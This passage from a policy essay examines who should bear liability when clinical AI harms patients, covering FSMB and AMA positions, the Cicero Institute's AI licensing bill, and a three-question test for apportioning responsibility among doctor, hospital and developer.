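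In May, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular attention to AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup on Regulation*, 2026). In December, it called for tighter oversight and accountability for AI tools that deliver medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription (Landi, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, 2026). The federation's recommendations take effect only in states whose boards adopt them.

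#### The AMA's two positions

The AMA's October framework takes the second approach. It assigns accountability according to "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm", as Nonalgorithmic quotes it. Developers answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they deploy it, and physicians for the clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise. The reasoning, as Vaidya (2026) summarises it in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, is that physicians shouldn't have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

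This is the fairest of the four, and it would divide responsibility sensibly in the blood-thinner case, where the developer let the software use an old result, the hospital set the pace and the doctor signed. It would also make the lawsuit longer, because the patient's lawyer needs the software's logs, the hospital's rota and an expert on each. American patients would benefit from disclosure rules like the EU's.

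Bettelheim reports that the AMA went further in November, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If an organisation requires physicians to use a particular AI product, the AMA wants hospitals, health systems, insurers and vendors to be responsible for any resulting harmful errors.

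The last demand is reasonable, because a doctor who has to use a tool didn't choose its risks. The shield is harder to defend, and much depends on how a court reads "as intended". Most developers intend a clinician to check the output carefully. On a strict reading, a doctor who approves a draft after 30 seconds hasn't used the tool as intended and gets no protection. On a loose reading, a doctor who never reads anything gets full protection. The October principle avoids this problem because it bases responsibility on what the doctor could actually have done.

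The AMA represents physicians and predictably wants to limit their liability. Other groups also prefer rules that put the burden elsewhere. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

#### When the AI acts alone

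If the AI had sent the blood-thinner prescription itself, it would make little sense to blame a doctor who never saw it. Utah has already agreed not to discipline the clinician named on a Doctronic renewal solely for being named. The obvious parties to hold responsible are the developer, which built the system, and the hospital, which let it act. The maker of the diabetic eye device set a precedent by saying that it accepts liability for the device's errors and carries malpractice insurance. It could do that because the device has one narrow task with a known error rate, which an insurer can price.

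Abulibdeh's viewpoint would shift liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI, whether or not the AI acts alone. It also proposes community-owned bodies with authority to suspend harmful systems.

If a liability rule makes a developer pay for harm only when its AI acts alone, and makes a doctor pay when she approves the AI's output, the developer's cheapest protection is a doctor who approves everything. She protects the company even if she never catches an error. Lawmakers who choose this approach should therefore make the developer prove that the doctor's review was real before it can pass on any of the cost.

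#### Licensing AI

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model state bill to license AI as a new kind of healthcare provider. A company would hold the licence, and at the highest licence level its AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human supervising each case. Versions introduced in Idaho and Iowa in 2026 failed. The institute's earlier version of the model bill, *The AI Medical Services Act*, argues that shortages of doctors already cause harm and that people will use AI whatever legislators do, so it is better used inside the healthcare system than outside it.

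One strength of the bill is that version 2.1, posted in September, recognizes a provider–patient relationship when such a service treats a patient who relies on it. The company would also have to carry insurance, so a patient would have an identifiable defendant that owed a duty of care and could pay damages. Patients cannot be sure of that when a contract and a doctor's signature separate them from the developer.

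The rest of the bill makes the licence easy to get and hard to restrict. A state has 90 days to decide on an application, and if it misses the deadline, the company gets a two-year provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. A rule that materially restricts what AI providers may do needs a two-thirds vote of a board the governor appoints. The physician each company names as medical director isn't automatically liable for the AI's outputs.

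The bill also caps non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain and lost independence, during the trial period. A cap like this hurts retired patients most. The man with the brain bleed would have no lost wages to claim, so apart from the cost of his care, most of his claim would be non-economic.

The AMA also uses the word "licensure", but much more narrowly. A footnote in its October framework for AI that takes on clinical functions defines it as authorisation to operate "in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". An AI could then be licensed for a function such as renewing statins, but everything else would remain forbidden. The AMA rejects the broader idea of licensing AI to practice medicine in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, whose full title includes the answer "Not AI". A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March sought model legislation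 to stop the FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

Licensing AI for a single function is better because, as with narrow task limits, people can test whether it does that task safely. Cicero's standard for a full licence is performance at least as good as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". That is far too vague for a whole profession, though it would be reasonable for one task if performance were measured independently.

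### Matching responsibility to power

A hospital can assign responsibility without waiting for legislators. When it investigates an error or negotiates a contract, it can ask whether each person and organisation involved could have known about the problem, had time to act, and was able to stop it. Those who meet all three conditions should bear responsibility. If a person or organisation doesn't meet one, the investigation should move to whoever caused that.

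| | Could they have known? | Did they have time? | Could they have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes, the new kidney result was in the record | No, she had 30 seconds | Yes, she could reject the draft |
| Hospital | Yes, it set the pace and could test its reviewers | Yes | Yes, by allowing more time or connecting the current results |
| Developer | Yes, it decided which results the software would accept | Yes | Yes, by blocking drafts based on old results |

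On these facts, most of the responsibility belongs to the hospital and the developer, but small changes in the facts would alter that. If the screen had shown the new kidney result in red beside the dose, 30 seconds would have been enough to notice it, and the doctor would have much less excuse. If the developer had warned the hospital in writing to connect current results and the hospital hadn't done so, the hospital would bear more of the blame.

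The investigator should rely on records, not job descriptions. The log shows what the doctor had on her screen and for how long, the rota shows how many drafts she had to review, and a trial rejection shows whether the pharmacy would have stopped the order. A contract clause stating that clinicians make all final decisions does not establish any of these facts.

A lack of time on the day doesn't by itself excuse the doctor. If she had approved drafts at that speed for a year, she knew she wasn't checking them, and she could have told the hospital or refused to sign. How realistic those options were depends on what happened to colleagues who complained. If the hospital ignored or punished them, it bears more of the responsibility.

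A model may fail in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Asking the three questions then won't identify anyone to blame, although the patient is just as badly hurt. He would get nothing from a claim that requires proof of carelessness. The EU directive may help because it requires him to prove a defect rather than fault. But a developer can avoid liability if the science of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. A compensation fund paid for by developers and hospitals would cover the patient whether or not the developer has that defence.
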